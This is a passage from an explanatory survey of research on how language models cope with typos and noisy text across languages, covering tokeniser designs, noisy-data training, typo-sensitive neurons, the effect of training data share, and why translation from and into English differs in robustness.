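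Newer designs reduce the computation needed by grouping bytes into longer units, but they may lose some of the robustness to noise. The Byte Latent Transformer, with a billion parameters, had a relative drop from noise of 6% in English and 23% in the other languages. The smaller version of Bolmo, which was trained on English, had a drop of 23% in English, more than any of the 14 TokSuite models. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that such models learn their own form of tokenisation and may inherit its weaknesses. Both models were also trained differently from the TokSuite models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the design.

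Researchers can also calculate the probability of each byte from an existing model without retraining it. Altıntaş and colleagues tried this on their model with Gemma 2's tokeniser. The relative drop from noise in languages other than English fell from 25% to 19%, but average accuracy on the clean questions fell sharply, from 86% to 65%.

Pixel-based models turn text into an image and read small patches of it. A misspelt word looks much like the correct one, and the number of patches hardly changes. Tang and colleagues compared one such model, PIXEL, with BERT on English text containing MulTypo's errors. At a typo rate of 40%, PIXEL's scores fell by a relative 3.5% on film reviews and 7.2% on inference, while BERT's fell by 20.4% and 23.7%. PIXEL scores lower than BERT on clean text, but that doesn't explain such a large difference in robustness.

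But PIXEL is much harder to train for a task. In one comparison, a small increase in the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step, cut successful training runs from nine out of ten to none, while BERT succeeded every time. The two models also learned in different ways, so the absence of a tokeniser may not be the only reason for PIXEL's robustness. The study also did not test noisy text in other languages. On clean text, PIXEL transferred what it had learned in English to five other languages better than BERT did, averaging 43.5% on XNLI against BERT's 37.6%, but random guessing would score 33.3%. XLM-R, which has a tokeniser but learned from many languages, scored 71.9%.

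In *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach*, Yang, Lan and colleagues (2025) tested a model that receives each token as a small picture and predicts the next token as text. When they replaced half the characters in English passages, perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text, rose from 139 to 485 for the pixel model and from 269 to 79,457 for a similar text model. But the experiment assumed that noisy text would keep the token boundaries of the clean text, so it leaves out re-segmentation, which Yang and colleagues describe as an open problem. The replacements also looked like the original letters, which favours a model that reads images. A typo such as "doctro" would be a harder test for it.

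### Better vocabularies and more varied training

A less radical remedy is to choose better tokens. Rathore and colleagues modified BPE so that it avoids joining characters across the boundary between a root and its prefix or ending. Ordinary BPE ranks each possible merge by its frequency. Their method, SuTRA, multiplies that frequency by a penalty:

merge score = frequency × (share of cases that cross no boundary)^γ

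The exponent γ starts high and falls during training, so the program builds roots first and attaches endings later. With the resulting vocabulary, small changes to a word almost never altered the tokens of its root. SuTRA scored higher than BPE when translating between Hindi and Marathi in both directions, but that test does not show whether a model using SuTRA would translate noisy text better.

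Developers can also keep the vocabulary and train the model on several segmentations of the same text. Ghosh and Jyothi tried this with light extra training on 1,116 English science questions. One version repeated each question 30 times with the normal segmentation, and another used 30 copies that included many different segmentations. They tested the model in all the languages.

| Training | Score, normal segmentation | Score, random segmentation | Relative drop |
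|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 78.3 | 71.8 | 8.5% |
| 30 copies, normal segmentation | 81.2 | 73.7 | 9.4% |
| 30 copies, varied segmentations | 81.8 | 74.8 | 8.6% |

Training on varied segmentations raised both scores, even in languages that were not part of the extra training. Ghosh and Jyothi call it an effective way to reduce sensitivity to tokenisation, but the relative drop stayed almost exactly the same. Most of the improvement came from repeating the questions, since repeating them with normal segmentation produced 2.9 of the 3.5 points gained on normal text. Varying the segmentation mainly prevented the slight increase in sensitivity that repetition alone caused.

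Exposing a model to varied segmentations earlier and more extensively may work better. Steger, Li and colleagues varied the segmentation at random during a model's original training in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026). This raised accuracy, and repeating it when the model was later trained for a task made the model substantially more robust to unfamiliar segmentations. The words in that test are still spelled correctly, so a model that passes it has learned to recognise "doctor" in pieces, which is only part of what it needs to understand "doctro".

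## How training data could teach a model to read through errors

A model that reads "doctro" has to work out that it means "doctor". More training text in a language could help by showing the model the misspelling itself, teaching it enough of the language to infer the word from context, or giving it a better representation of each word.

### What each explanation predicts

Web text contains many typing errors, so a training set of billions of English pages probably contains "teh" in place of "the" thousands of times. If this exposure makes models robust to errors, common misspellings should do less harm than rare ones. Extra training text should then help only if it contains errors, so carefully edited text, such as laws or encyclopaedia articles, would add little.

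A model can learn to infer a misspelled word from its context without seeing errors in training. In "The doctro prescribed antibiotics", the other words leave few possibilities for the second word. A model that relies on context should cope with misspellings it has never seen, and training on clean text should make it better at this. But it should struggle with names and numbers, which context seldom determines, and do much worse when the surrounding words also contain errors.

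Training data could affect robustness through word representations. Training adjusts a token's representation whenever the token occurs, so frequent words get better representations, which may also be less affected by errors. If so, an error in a common word should do less harm than one in a rare word, and a robust model should represent "doctro" almost as it represents "doctor".

A language with more text normally has an advantage in all three respects, so comparing English with Bengali cannot show which of them matters. Experiments that change one thing at a time are more useful.

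### Recovery from unfamiliar errors

Realistic typos do less harm than random ones, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because models have seen similar errors in training. But they did not check the training text, and other research shows that a model can recover from errors without having seen any.

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small models only on correct number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They then removed or replaced some of the numbers and asked the models for the next one. With 40% of the numbers corrupted, a model still answered correctly about half the time. A model can therefore learn to recover from errors without seeing any in training. But number sequences are far more predictable than sentences, so the result is weak evidence of how much context helps in ordinary text.

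Context seems to help a great deal in English. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, studied words such as "form" and "from", which become indistinguishable if a reader ignores the order of the inner letters. When they hid one such word in each of 2.55 million sentences, BERT gave the correct word a higher probability than the alternatives 96.6% of the time. Accuracy hardly depended on how common the word was (the correlation was 0.10), as one would expect if the predictions depended mainly on context.

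The test was easier in some ways than reading a real typo, because the rest of the sentence was clean and there were usually only two candidates. BERT did badly when both words could fit. For example, it chose "spectre" over "sceptre" in only 39% of the sentences where "spectre" was correct. Sperduti and Moreo tested only English, and the same test in a low-resource language would show whether models are worse at using context in that language.

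Models also use the letters that remain in a misspelt word. Garg and Beck tested five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on English questions. Shuffling the inner letters of words did less harm than deleting the words or replacing them with words such as "the". If the models had relied on context alone, a misspelt word would have been no more useful than a missing one.

Exposure can still help when it is extensive. Sperduti and Moreo trained small versions of BERT from scratch on English Wikipedia, one with normal spelling and one with the inner letters of every longer word in alphabetical order. On a set of English language tasks, the first averaged 71.2 and the second 67.5, but the second reached 70.9 after four times as much training. It had learned the altered forms almost as well as real words. However, each word always had the same altered form, so this is more like learning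 a new spelling system than coping with unpredictable slips.

### Neurons and attention heads that respond to typos

In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) studied which parts of a model react to typing errors. They gave models English dictionary definitions and asked for the word, such as "cygnet" for "a young swan". They kept only definitions that a model answered correctly, then inserted a random letter or digit into the most important word, producing, for example, "a youneg swan".

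They first looked at neurons, units that each output a single number, called an activation. A neuron might react to "youneg" only because the tokeniser cuts it into more pieces than "young". The researchers therefore added a control version with the correct spelling but an extra cut, such as "y" and "oung". They scored each neuron as follows:

typo score = average activation with typos − the larger of its averages on clean text and on the control

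Tsuji and colleagues called the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores typo neurons. All the models had many of these in the middle layers, or stages, of their calculation. Gemma 2 also had many in its early layers, and Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had many in their late layers. Earlier research suggests that early and late layers deal mostly with neighbouring tokens and middle layers with the wider context. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that models use both neighbouring tokens and the wider context to repair typos, and that the middle layers play the central role.

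They then switched off the typo neurons by setting their output to zero, and compared the effect with switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Each table cell gives accuracy on clean definitions first, then on definitions with one typo.

| Model | All neurons on | Random neurons off | Typo neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 100% / 86% | 98% / 87% | 84% / 73% |
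| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% / 95% | 98% / 94% | 96% / 91% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 100% / 94% | 99% / 93% | 83% / 80% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 100% / 96% | 99% / 96% | 93% / 85% |

The typo neurons matter more than random ones, but they do more than correct spelling. In six of the ten models, switching them off lowered scores more on clean text than on text with typos. The opposite happened in only three, all from the Qwen family. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that these neurons also process grammar and word structure in general. If so, a model that is better at a language may also be better at repairing typos in it, without any separate skill for handling errors.

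The results for attention heads are less clear. An attention head is a component that controls how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The heads that reacted most to typos spread their attention more widely over the text, which fits the idea that they gather information from context. But switching off these heads in the largest Gemma model lowered accuracy on text with typos from 95% to 67%, while switching off random heads lowered it to 33%. The experiment therefore does not show that the typo heads have a special role.

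The method also cannot separate neurons that repair an error from neurons that the error disrupts, because both would have unusual activations. Garg and Beck instead ran a model on damaged text and replaced some of its internal values with those from a run on the clean version. In the early layers, the replacement mattered most at the positions of the damaged words. In later layers, it mattered more at the undamaged positions, and finally at the position where the model predicts its answer. By then the effects of the error have spread to other positions, so restoring the values at the damaged word alone is too late to undo them.

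Both studies used English text, so they cannot show whether a model has fewer typo neurons for Bengali than for English, or whether the same neurons respond to typos in both languages.

### Data share and the size of the loss

If the amount of training text determines robustness, models should lose more accuracy on noisy text in languages with less training text. The table compares mT5's training data in each language with the accuracy its largest version loses on the XNLI inference test, using figures from Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues. The last column adjusts the loss for guessing and for the unequal number of errors in each language's text.

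| Language | Text available (billion tokens) | Data share | Absolute drop (points) | Chance-corrected drop per 10 errors in 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,733 | 5.7% | 5.3 | 6.5% |
| Spanish | 433 | 3.1% | 4.2 | 7.0% |
| German | 347 | 3.1% | 4.4 | 6.4% |
| French | 318 | 2.9% | 3.9 | 6.3% |
| Turkish | 71 | 1.9% | 3.4 | 4.2% |
| Hindi | 24 | 1.2% | 5.1 | 10.9% |

English had 114 times as much text available as Hindi, but its data share was less than five times as large. Data share is only weakly related to robustness. Its correlation with the absolute drop is +0.39, meaning that languages with more data tended to lose slightly more. Its correlation with the adjusted drop is −0.32, which is in the expected direction. Six languages are too few to distinguish either figure from chance, and without Hindi the second correlation would also be positive.

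Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues calculated similar correlations for all their models, and the results varied by task. More text in a language was generally associated with higher scores on clean input, but when the task was finding names, this held only for mT5.

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues also compared models and found that mT5 lost the fewest points on average. They think the main reason is that it had far more training text than the others. On the name-finding task, however, its losses were small partly because its scores on clean text were low. The largest mT5 lost 1.9 points from a clean score of 45.2, and the much smaller mBERT lost 3.9 from 90.2, so each lost about 4% of its clean score. BLOOM and Falcon also had more training text than mBERT but lost more points on average, which the researchers attribute to the two models' training on next-word prediction.

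OLMo 2 was trained mostly on English text. If a language's share of the training data affects robustness, typos should hurt OLMo 2 more than the multilingual Gemma 3 and Qwen3 in other languages, but not in English. The table gives the chance-corrected drops in score at a typo rate of 10%, estimated from Zhao and colleagues' average scores with each task weighted equally.

| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | OLMo 2 |
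|---|---|---|---|
| English | −3% | 8% | 4% |
| German | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| French | 4% | 5% | 10% |
| Hindi | 15% | 17% | 23% |
| Bengali | 14% | 26% | 15% |

Of the three families, OLMo loses the most in German, French and Hindi but not in English, which supports the idea that a language's share of the training data matters. In Bengali, however, Qwen loses far more than OLMo. OLMo's Hindi and Bengali figures are rough because its scores on clean text are close to guessing. The families also differ in their tokenisers and training methods, which may contribute to the pattern.

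### Training on noisy text

Developers can also add errors to the training text. Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues did this with BLOOM, the model whose performance dropped the most on the name-finding task. They trained one version on clean examples and another on examples with simulated keyboard errors, then tested both on text with the same kind of error.

| Language | Training examples | Clean score | Noisy score | Absolute drop |
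|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Clean | 45.7 | 39.6 | 6.1 |
| English | Noisy | 43.5 | 40.1 | 3.4 |
| Spanish | Clean | 66.4 | 56.8 | 9.6 |
| Spanish | Noisy | 64.4 | 59.5 | 4.9 |
| French | Clean | 62.2 | 53.1 | 9.2 |
| French | Noisy | 60.0 | 54.7 | 5.3 |

The absolute drop in English almost halved, mostly because the clean score fell, while the noisy score rose by only half a point. Spanish improved more on noisy text, gaining 2.7 points, but lost 2.0 on clean text. The drops alone overstate the benefit in all three languages.

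Training on corrupted data need not lower a model's clean accuracy. After Garg and Beck further trained one of their number models on moderately corrupted sequences, it tolerated corruption of 90% of the numbers, up from 40%, before its accuracy fell to half. Its clean accuracy did not measurably change. Number sequences are much simpler than language, so this does not show that language models would also keep their clean accuracy.

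Many people type Twi, a widely spoken but low-resource language in Ghana, without its special letters, writing "e" for "ɛ" and "o" for "ɔ". Annan, Aziz and Moore (2026), in *MargEmbed-Akan*, trained a model to find the English passage that answers a Twi question. They started from AfriE5, an existing model for African languages, and trained it on English questions machine-translated into Twi. For 25% of the Twi questions, they added a copy without the special letters, and for 15%, a copy with similar-looking characters in their place.

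The model was tested on 1,221 questions written by native speakers. The score is 100 if the model always ranks the right passage first. The right passage counts for less the lower it ranks, and for nothing outside the top ten.

| Model | Questions as written | Without ɛ and ɔ | Absolute drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MargEmbed-Akan | 71.5 | 69.5 | 2.0 |
| Google gemini-embedding-001 | 66.6 | 62.0 | 4.6 |
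| AfriE5 | 66.6 | 61.5 | 5.1 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 53.4 | 53.0 | 0.4 |

The new model started as a copy of AfriE5, so AfriE5 is the most useful comparison. The extra training more than halved the drop. It also raised the score on normal spelling by 5 points, so the model may have become more robust partly by learning more Twi. Annan and colleagues cannot separate the two effects because they trained the model only once and did not test a version without the spelling variants. Two earlier attempts with other training methods improved robustness to missing letters but not retrieval with standard Twi, which suggests that a model can learn to handle spelling variants without getting better at the language in general.

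OpenAI's model lost the least, which Annan and colleagues attribute to its low scores in Twi. But a score of 53 could still fall a long way, so low scores may not fully explain the small loss. The model might rely mainly on names and English words in the questions, which seldom contain the missing letters. It probably understands little Twi, because in a separate test on Bible passages it ranked the correct English translation first for only 25% of Twi passages, compared with 95% for MargEmbed-Akan.

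Dropping two letters is also a very regular change, so the same training might help much less with typing errors.

### Clean text or noisy text

Noisy training gives a model both more text in the language and experience of errors. To separate the two, Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, continued training Llama-2-7B on German, Italian and Arabic web pages. One version trained only on clean text. Another trained on a mix in which about half the documents stayed clean and the rest had some words with a random letter added, removed, replaced or swapped with its neighbour.

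The researchers used texts in dialects such as Bavarian, Neapolitan and Moroccan Arabic, whose spelling differs from that of the standard language, rather than texts with typing errors. For each task, such as identifying what a user wants or finding names, they trained a simple classifier on standard text and tested it on dialect. The table gives each language's average gain over the original model across three tasks.

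| Language | Extra clean text | Extra text with letter errors |
|---|---|---|
| German | +1.9 points | +5.7 points |
| Italian | +2.9 points | +3.6 points |
| Arabic | +3.7 points | +3.6 points |

Averaged across the three languages, training on clean text gave about two-thirds of the gain that training on noisy text did. This is good evidence that more text can help a model with unfamiliar spellings even if the text contains no added errors. However, adding letter errors tripled the gain in German but made no difference on average in Arabic. One possible reason is that Llama's tokeniser already cuts Arabic almost into single characters, so a wrong letter hardly changes how it splits a word.

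The two kinds of training also seem to work differently. After training on clean text, the gains were larger where the model had become better at predicting text, although the correlation was modest (0.38). After training on text with letter errors, the gains were larger where the model had come to represent standard and dialect sentences more similarly (correlation 0.81), and were unrelated to better prediction (0.01). The random errors did not imitate any dialect, so the model must have learned to tolerate different spellings in general rather than learning particular misspellings.

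These results may not transfer fully to typing errors, because dialects also differ in vocabulary and grammar. But they suggest that more clean text could help languages that have little of it, and that artificial errors may help most where the tokeniser keeps long pieces of words intact.

### The same amount of text in every language

If low-resource languages did worse only because they have less text, they should do as well as other languages when every language has the same amount. In *Interference Matrix*, Alastruey, Janeiro and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 83 languages, with a million text samples for each language. They trained one model for each language and one for each pair, then measured how well each model predicted hidden words.

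Their paper also uses the word "robustness", but for something different. A language is robust in their sense if the model's predictions in it get only slightly worse when a second language joins the training data. They did not test typing errors. They calculated the effect of language B on language A as

interference score = (error with A alone − error with A and B) ÷ error with A alone

For example, if adding Irish raised the prediction error for Welsh from 4.0 to 4.4, the score would be −10%. A language's robustness is its average score over all possible partners.

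Low-resource languages were less robust on average, even though they had as many training samples as the others. Adding them to the training data also did more harm to the other languages. Alastruey and colleagues think the likely reason is lower-quality text, which makes a language harder to learn and easier to disrupt. They also mention other possible reasons, such as how well the tokeniser covers a language. The experiment equalised the number of sentences but not the number of tokens.

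The study gives only indirect evidence about typos. It shows that equal amounts of text do not make languages equally easy to learn, so a language could remain fragile even if developers collected much more text in it. It also classifies Hindi and Bengali as high-resource, although Zhao and colleagues found some of the largest losses from typing errors in these languages. Languages in Latin and Cyrillic script were less robust to a second language than those in Hebrew or Devanagari, the script of Hindi. One would expect the opposite if a familiar script protected languages in every respect.

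### Why the causes are hard to separate

Languages with a large share of the training data often also have better text, a more familiar script and less fragmentation. If noise lowers a model's performance more in Bengali than in English, any of these differences could be responsible. Token counts also don't measure quality, and a model learns less from a billion tokens of repetitive or badly translated pages than from a billion tokens of good writing.

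Comparing more languages helps only if they combine these features in different ways. In mT5, for example, Turkish loses much less than Hindi, but the two languages differ in script and word length, and Turkish had about three times as much text available. The exceptions, Russian and Greek, suggest that neither script nor the amount of text is enough on its own.

Researchers would have to reverse TokSuite's design to isolate the effect of data share, keeping the tokeniser and model the same while varying the amount of text in one language. For example, they could train versions on 1, 10 and 50 billion tokens of Bengali and test them on the same questions with the same errors. Training a second set of models on the same amounts of text, but with natural misspellings corrected, would show how much of any improvement came from seeing errors.

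## Why translation from English and into English respond differently

To test translation, Zhao and colleagues used FLORES-200, which contains the same sentences in about 200 languages. They paired English with each of the other 11 MulTypo languages and took 500 sentences for each direction. They used MulTypo to add errors to the source sentences and BLEU to measure the quality of the output.

Translation from English was generally more robust to noise than translation into English in all three model families. In Qwen and OLMo, the difference is clearest in low-resource languages with their own scripts, such as Armenian and Georgian. Zhao and colleagues think that errors in such languages make the source harder for the model to understand, which then worsens the translation. They present the scores only as charts, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

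### Two languages change at once

Reversing the direction changes both the language that contains the errors and the target language, so the gap has several possible explanations. Errors in Bengali also do more harm than errors in English on most tasks that involve no translation. The translation result may be another example of this, in which case it would not be evidence about English as a target language. But source errors could also do more harm when the model has to write English, or BLEU could be more sensitive to mistakes in English output. The MulTypo test cannot separate these explanations.

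Adding a third language would help. Suppose, with invented figures, that typing errors cause a relative drop of 6% from English to French and 18% from Bengali to English. Researchers could then test Bengali to French:

- If the drop is also about 18%, the noised language explains the gap. Bengali errors do the same harm whether the model writes English or French.
- If the drop is about 6%, the target language explains it. Errors in Bengali and English do equal harm when the model writes French, and the extra loss appears only when it writes English.
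- If the drop is somewhere in between, both languages contribute.

A comparison of Bengali to English with Bengali to French can use the same noisy sentences, so the amount of noise is equal, but BLEU scores for English and French output are not directly comparable. A comparison of English to French with Bengali to French can use the same reference translations, but the same typo rate may damage English and Bengali text unequally. A result would be much more convincing if it appeared in both comparisons.

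FLORES-200 already contains the sentences needed for the experiment, but the 11 languages other than English form 110 combinations of source and target, so testing them would take more computing time. No published study appears to have run this experiment with typing errors.

Translation without English also tends to start from a lower score on clean text. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, tested 15 models on 22 translation directions and found substantially lower COMET scores on the 10 that did not include English. Some of the gap may come from the choice of text, because the texts for directions with English came from a translation competition and the others from sources such as TED talks and Swiss government documents. But a lower starting score would make the absolute drop from noise for Bengali to French hard to compare with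 the drop for Bengali to English.

One older study did use noisy text and a pair without English. Supryadi, Pan and Xiong (2024), in *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, collected 1,001 Indonesian comments from Twitter and translated them into Chinese with four versions of NLLB, Meta's translation model for about 200 languages. BLEU scores ranged from 11.0 to 14.0, but the comments had no corrected versions, so the scores don't show how much of the difficulty came from the noise. Small differences in BLEU can also be unreliable. The smallest model scored slightly higher than the next one up (11.4 against 11.0), but human evaluation favoured the larger model.

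### How scoring affects the gap

Translation from English into a low-resource language often has a low BLEU score even on clean text, so the score has less room to fall. Which direction appears more robust can then depend on whether the drop is measured in absolute or relative terms.

For example, in the older paper *Is Robustness Transferable across Languages in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation?*, Pan, Supryadi and Xiong (2023) trained small translation models from scratch on transcripts of TED talks. They then inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped characters in the source text, aiming to alter 10% of the words. The table gives BLEU scores for models trained on clean text, with the absolute and relative drops in brackets.

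| Other language | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| French | 43.1 → 28.0 (15.1; 35%) | 41.9 → 24.2 (17.7; 42%) |
| German | 28.7 → 16.6 (12.1; 42%) | 36.5 → 23.8 (12.7; 35%) |
| Arabic | 17.3 → 9.3 (8.0; 46%) | 31.9 → 22.8 (9.1; 29%) |

Translation from English is more robust in all three languages when measured by absolute drop, but only in French when measured by relative drop. Scores for translation from Japanese and Chinese into English fell very little (2.0 and 0.8 points), probably because these languages have no spaces between words and the program altered much less of the text.

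These models are far smaller and older than those in the MulTypo experiments, so their results do not show that the MulTypo finding would also reverse. But a chart of BLEU scores emphasizes absolute drops, and Zhao and colleagues do not report relative drops for each direction. The gap in Armenian and Georgian is especially hard to interpret because OLMo, which was built mainly from English text, probably writes both languages badly even when the source is clean. If so, a floor effect would make translation from English look robust in the languages where the gap is most visible.

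Zhao and colleagues' limit of 100 tokens per translation may add to this. In a language with a fragmentation rate of 5, 100 tokens is only 20 words, so the limit may have cut off some translations into heavily fragmented languages. A cut-off translation scores low whether or not the source has errors, and any damage after the cut is not counted, so the absolute drop from English would look smaller than it is. This is an inference, because the paper does not report how many translations reached the limit. The researchers set the limit after preliminary tests, so it may have been long enough for most languages.

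### Changing one language at a time

Pan and colleagues also trained models on noisy text, and their results suggest that robustness depends more on the source language than on the target. They first added errors to the English side of the English–French training data and left the other pairs clean. The model then did better on noisy English even when translating into languages other than French, recovering 46% of the points lost to errors for German, 48% for Arabic and 52% for Japanese.

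They then added errors to the French side of the French–English data. This time every pair had the same target language, English, but a different source language. The benefit was much smaller, with the model recovering 19% of the lost points for German, 24% for Spanish and 25% for Italian. Learning from noisy French helped the model less with noisy German than learning from noisy English had helped it with a new target language. If robustness depended mainly on the target language, the second experiment should have produced at least as large a benefit as the first.

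Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, compared both directions in larger models. They tested four systems: OPUS, a group of small models that each translate in one direction between two languages; NLLB; Tower, a 7-billion-parameter translation model based on Llama 2; and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They added one kind of error at a time to between 10% and 100% of the words in FLORES-200 and fitted a straight line to the losses:

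COMET points lost ≈ slope × share of words with an error

The slope is the estimated loss if every word contained an error. COMET received the clean source, so it scored the translation against what the writer meant. The table gives the slopes for swapped letters, with translation from English first and into English second.

| Model | German | French | Portuguese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 73.6 / 65.8 | 71.0 / 66.0 | 73.4 / 64.0 | 74.0 / 50.0 |
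| NLLB | 22.5 / 18.2 | 21.8 / 20.8 | 21.0 / 20.3 | 19.7 / 22.9 |
| Tower | 19.4 / 28.5 | 18.7 / 27.6 | 17.4 / 28.8 | 18.5 / 26.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.9 / 4.4 | 4.5 / 5.9 | 3.8 / 6.8 | 4.8 / 20.9 |

The effect of direction depends on the model. Four languages and four kinds of error (swapped letters, missing letters, doubled letters and presses of a neighbouring key) give 16 comparisons for each system. Tower and GPT-3.5 each lost more quality when translating into English in 14 of them, NLLB in 7 and OPUS in none. The results for the two general language models therefore match the MulTypo finding, while those for the older translation systems mostly do not.

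Training data may explain this. Tower's base model was trained mostly on English text, with much less German or Korean. OPUS was trained only on pairs of translated sentences, so it saw about as much of one language as of the other. If models handle noisy English better because they see more English in training, that advantage should largely disappear in OPUS, and it does. This does not explain why OPUS loses more when translating from English. Part of that difference may come from COMET, whose scores are not fully comparable across target languages.

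When the errors were in English, GPT-3.5 lost 3.8 to 4.8 points across target languages. When it translated into English, it lost from 4.4 points for German to 20.9 for Korean. The language containing the errors therefore seems to matter more than the target language, although Korean accounts for most of the wider range. Korean letters combine into syllable blocks, so swapping two letters can break up a whole block and may do more damage than the same error in German.

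Unequal clean scores cannot explain these results, because Tower and GPT-3.5 scored between 88 and 90 on clean text in every direction and so had about the same number of points to lose. This makes the comparison fairer than one based on BLEU. It covers only languages with plenty of text, so it provides little evidence about Armenian or Bengali.

Peters and Martins also translated tweets in English, German and Spanish, along with versions that people had corrected. They had no reference translations, so they used a metric that rates a translation from the source alone, and compared the ratings for the raw and corrected tweets. Tower lost 1.7 points from English to German and 2.2 from German to English. The gap for Spanish was similar, with losses of 1.5 from English and 2.0 into English. But about 8.9% of the words in the German tweets were noisy, compared with 7.7% in Spanish and 6.9% in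 English. Dividing each loss by the share of noisy words removes the gap for German and leaves a smaller one for Spanish.

The study's main purpose was to compare older and newer systems. On clean text from English to French, OPUS scored only 1.1 points below GPT-3.5, but swapped letters lowered its score by an estimated 71.0 points, compared with 4.5 for GPT-3.5. The open models had no special training for noisy text, and model size and the number of languages do not fully explain the improvement either. M2M, a multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters, lost nearly as much as OPUS, while an NLLB model of similar size lost far less. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so current models may lose less in both directions.

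### On clean text, translation into English usually scores higher

Translation into English looks less robust than translation from English in the MulTypo test, but it usually scores higher on clean text. *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (Nyalang and Debbarma, 2026) reports results for Kokborok, a language of northeast India with about 1.5 million speakers. A version of NLLB trained in both directions on 36,052 sentence pairs scored 38.56 BLEU from Kokborok to English and 15.25 from English to Kokborok.

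The size of the gap depends on the metric:

| Metric | Kokborok to English | English to Kokborok |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 38.56 | 15.25 |
| chrF | 53.92 | 47.67 |
| COMET | 0.693 | 0.696 |

BLEU probably exaggerates the difference, since it gives no credit for a word with a wrong ending. COMET shows no difference, but it was probably trained on little or no Kokborok, so its scores may not reflect the quality of the output. Human ratings suggest that the translations from English are better than a BLEU score of 15 implies. Three people rated 50 translations from English, taken from a different set of sentences, and gave them an average of 3.74 out of 5 for preserving the meaning.

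Nyalang and Debbarma attribute the gap to NLLB being better at generating English, having been trained on far more English text. But translation into English does not always score higher. The best systems in a 2025 competition, trained only on Bible text, scored 6.99 from English to Kokborok and 2.99 from Kokborok to English.

A similar gap exists in translation that doesn't involve English. In *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor*, Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues (2026) studied Romansh, a Swiss language with 40,000 to 60,000 speakers and six written varieties. They measured BLEU for translation to and from German and averaged the scores over the varieties.

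| Model | German to Romansh | Romansh to German |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 11.1 | 27.1 |
| Apertus (70 billion parameters) | 13.7 | 35.6 |
| GPT-4o | 22.7 | 48.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6 | 51.2 |

All four models score about twice as high or more when they translate into German, so the advantage seems to apply to high-resource target languages in general, including English.

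Vamvas and colleagues suggest three reasons, which they call speculative. Knowledge of related languages may help a model more with understanding than with writing. Someone who knows Italian can work out much of a Romansh sentence but could not write one correctly. A low-resource language may also lack a single standard, which makes it unclear what the model should write. Finally, a language with a high fragmentation rate needs more tokens for the same sentence, and each extra token is another chance for an error.

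The best-supported explanation is the lack of a single standard. When asked for Sutsilvan, the variety with the fewest speakers, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 10.0 against Sutsilvan references. The same output scored 27.2 against references in Rumantsch Grischun, the variety the Swiss government uses. Gemini had often written acceptable Romansh in the wrong variety. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on all six varieties scored 40.5 in Sutsilvan. Newer Gemini models mix up the varieties less but still favour the better-documented ones.

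### How both patterns can be true

A model's translation score on clean text depends heavily on how well it writes the target language, while the drop in score caused by typing errors depends more on how well it reads source text with errors. A model can therefore write good English from clean Bengali and still lose much of the meaning when the Bengali contains errors.

A simplified formula makes the distinction clearer:

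score = share of the source understood × score if the model understood everything

The figures in this example are invented.

| | English to Bengali | Bengali to English |
|---|---|---|
| Score if the model understood everything | 20 | 50 |
| Share understood, clean text | 100% | 90% |
| Share understood, noisy text | 95% | 72% |
| Clean score | 20 | 45 |
| Noisy score | 19 | 36 |
| Absolute drop | 1 point | 9 points |
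| Relative drop | 5% | 20% |

Translation into English scores higher with and without errors, but its score also drops more by both measures. Both are true because the model writes English better than Bengali and is also better at reading English with errors.

The formula also shows why absolute drops can mislead. Suppose errors reduced the model's understanding of English by 20% too. The score from English to Bengali would fall from 20 to 16, a loss of 4 points, compared with 9 from Bengali to English. Translation from English would still look more robust in points, even though errors reduced the model's understanding of both languages equally. The relative drop would be 20% in both directions.

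Reading and writing are not fully separate in translation, because a model that writes a language well can also use that knowledge to guess a missing word. But one result from Peters and Martins supports the distinction. As they swapped letters in more of the French words, NLLB and GPT-3.5 continued to write fluent English while translation quality fell. The errors seem to have damaged the models' understanding of the French more than their ability to write English.

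The main cause of the MulTypo result is therefore most likely the language that contains the noise, at least for general language models. Scoring may account for part of the gap, especially in languages that the models write badly. There is little evidence so far that writing English makes a translation more vulnerable to errors in the source.

### Errors in the instruction

A Bengali speaker who asks for a translation may write the instruction in English and make mistakes in it as well as in the source text. In *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?*, Schmidtová, Bafna and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes in the instruction separately by altering its English but leaving the source text and the names of the two languages unchanged. A typical altered instruction began "Tranzlate dhiss from". They tested six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash,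 on 500 passages for each of three translation directions: Czech to Ukrainian, German to English and English to Chinese.

Spelling errors did more harm than simplified or informal wording. The correlation between translation quality and the altered instruction's similarity to the original was 0.77 for random character changes, 0.49 for realistic spelling errors and 0.18 for a learner's simple phrasing. Most realistic errors mattered less than the choice of instruction, and a good instruction with a few mistakes could work better than a poor one with none.

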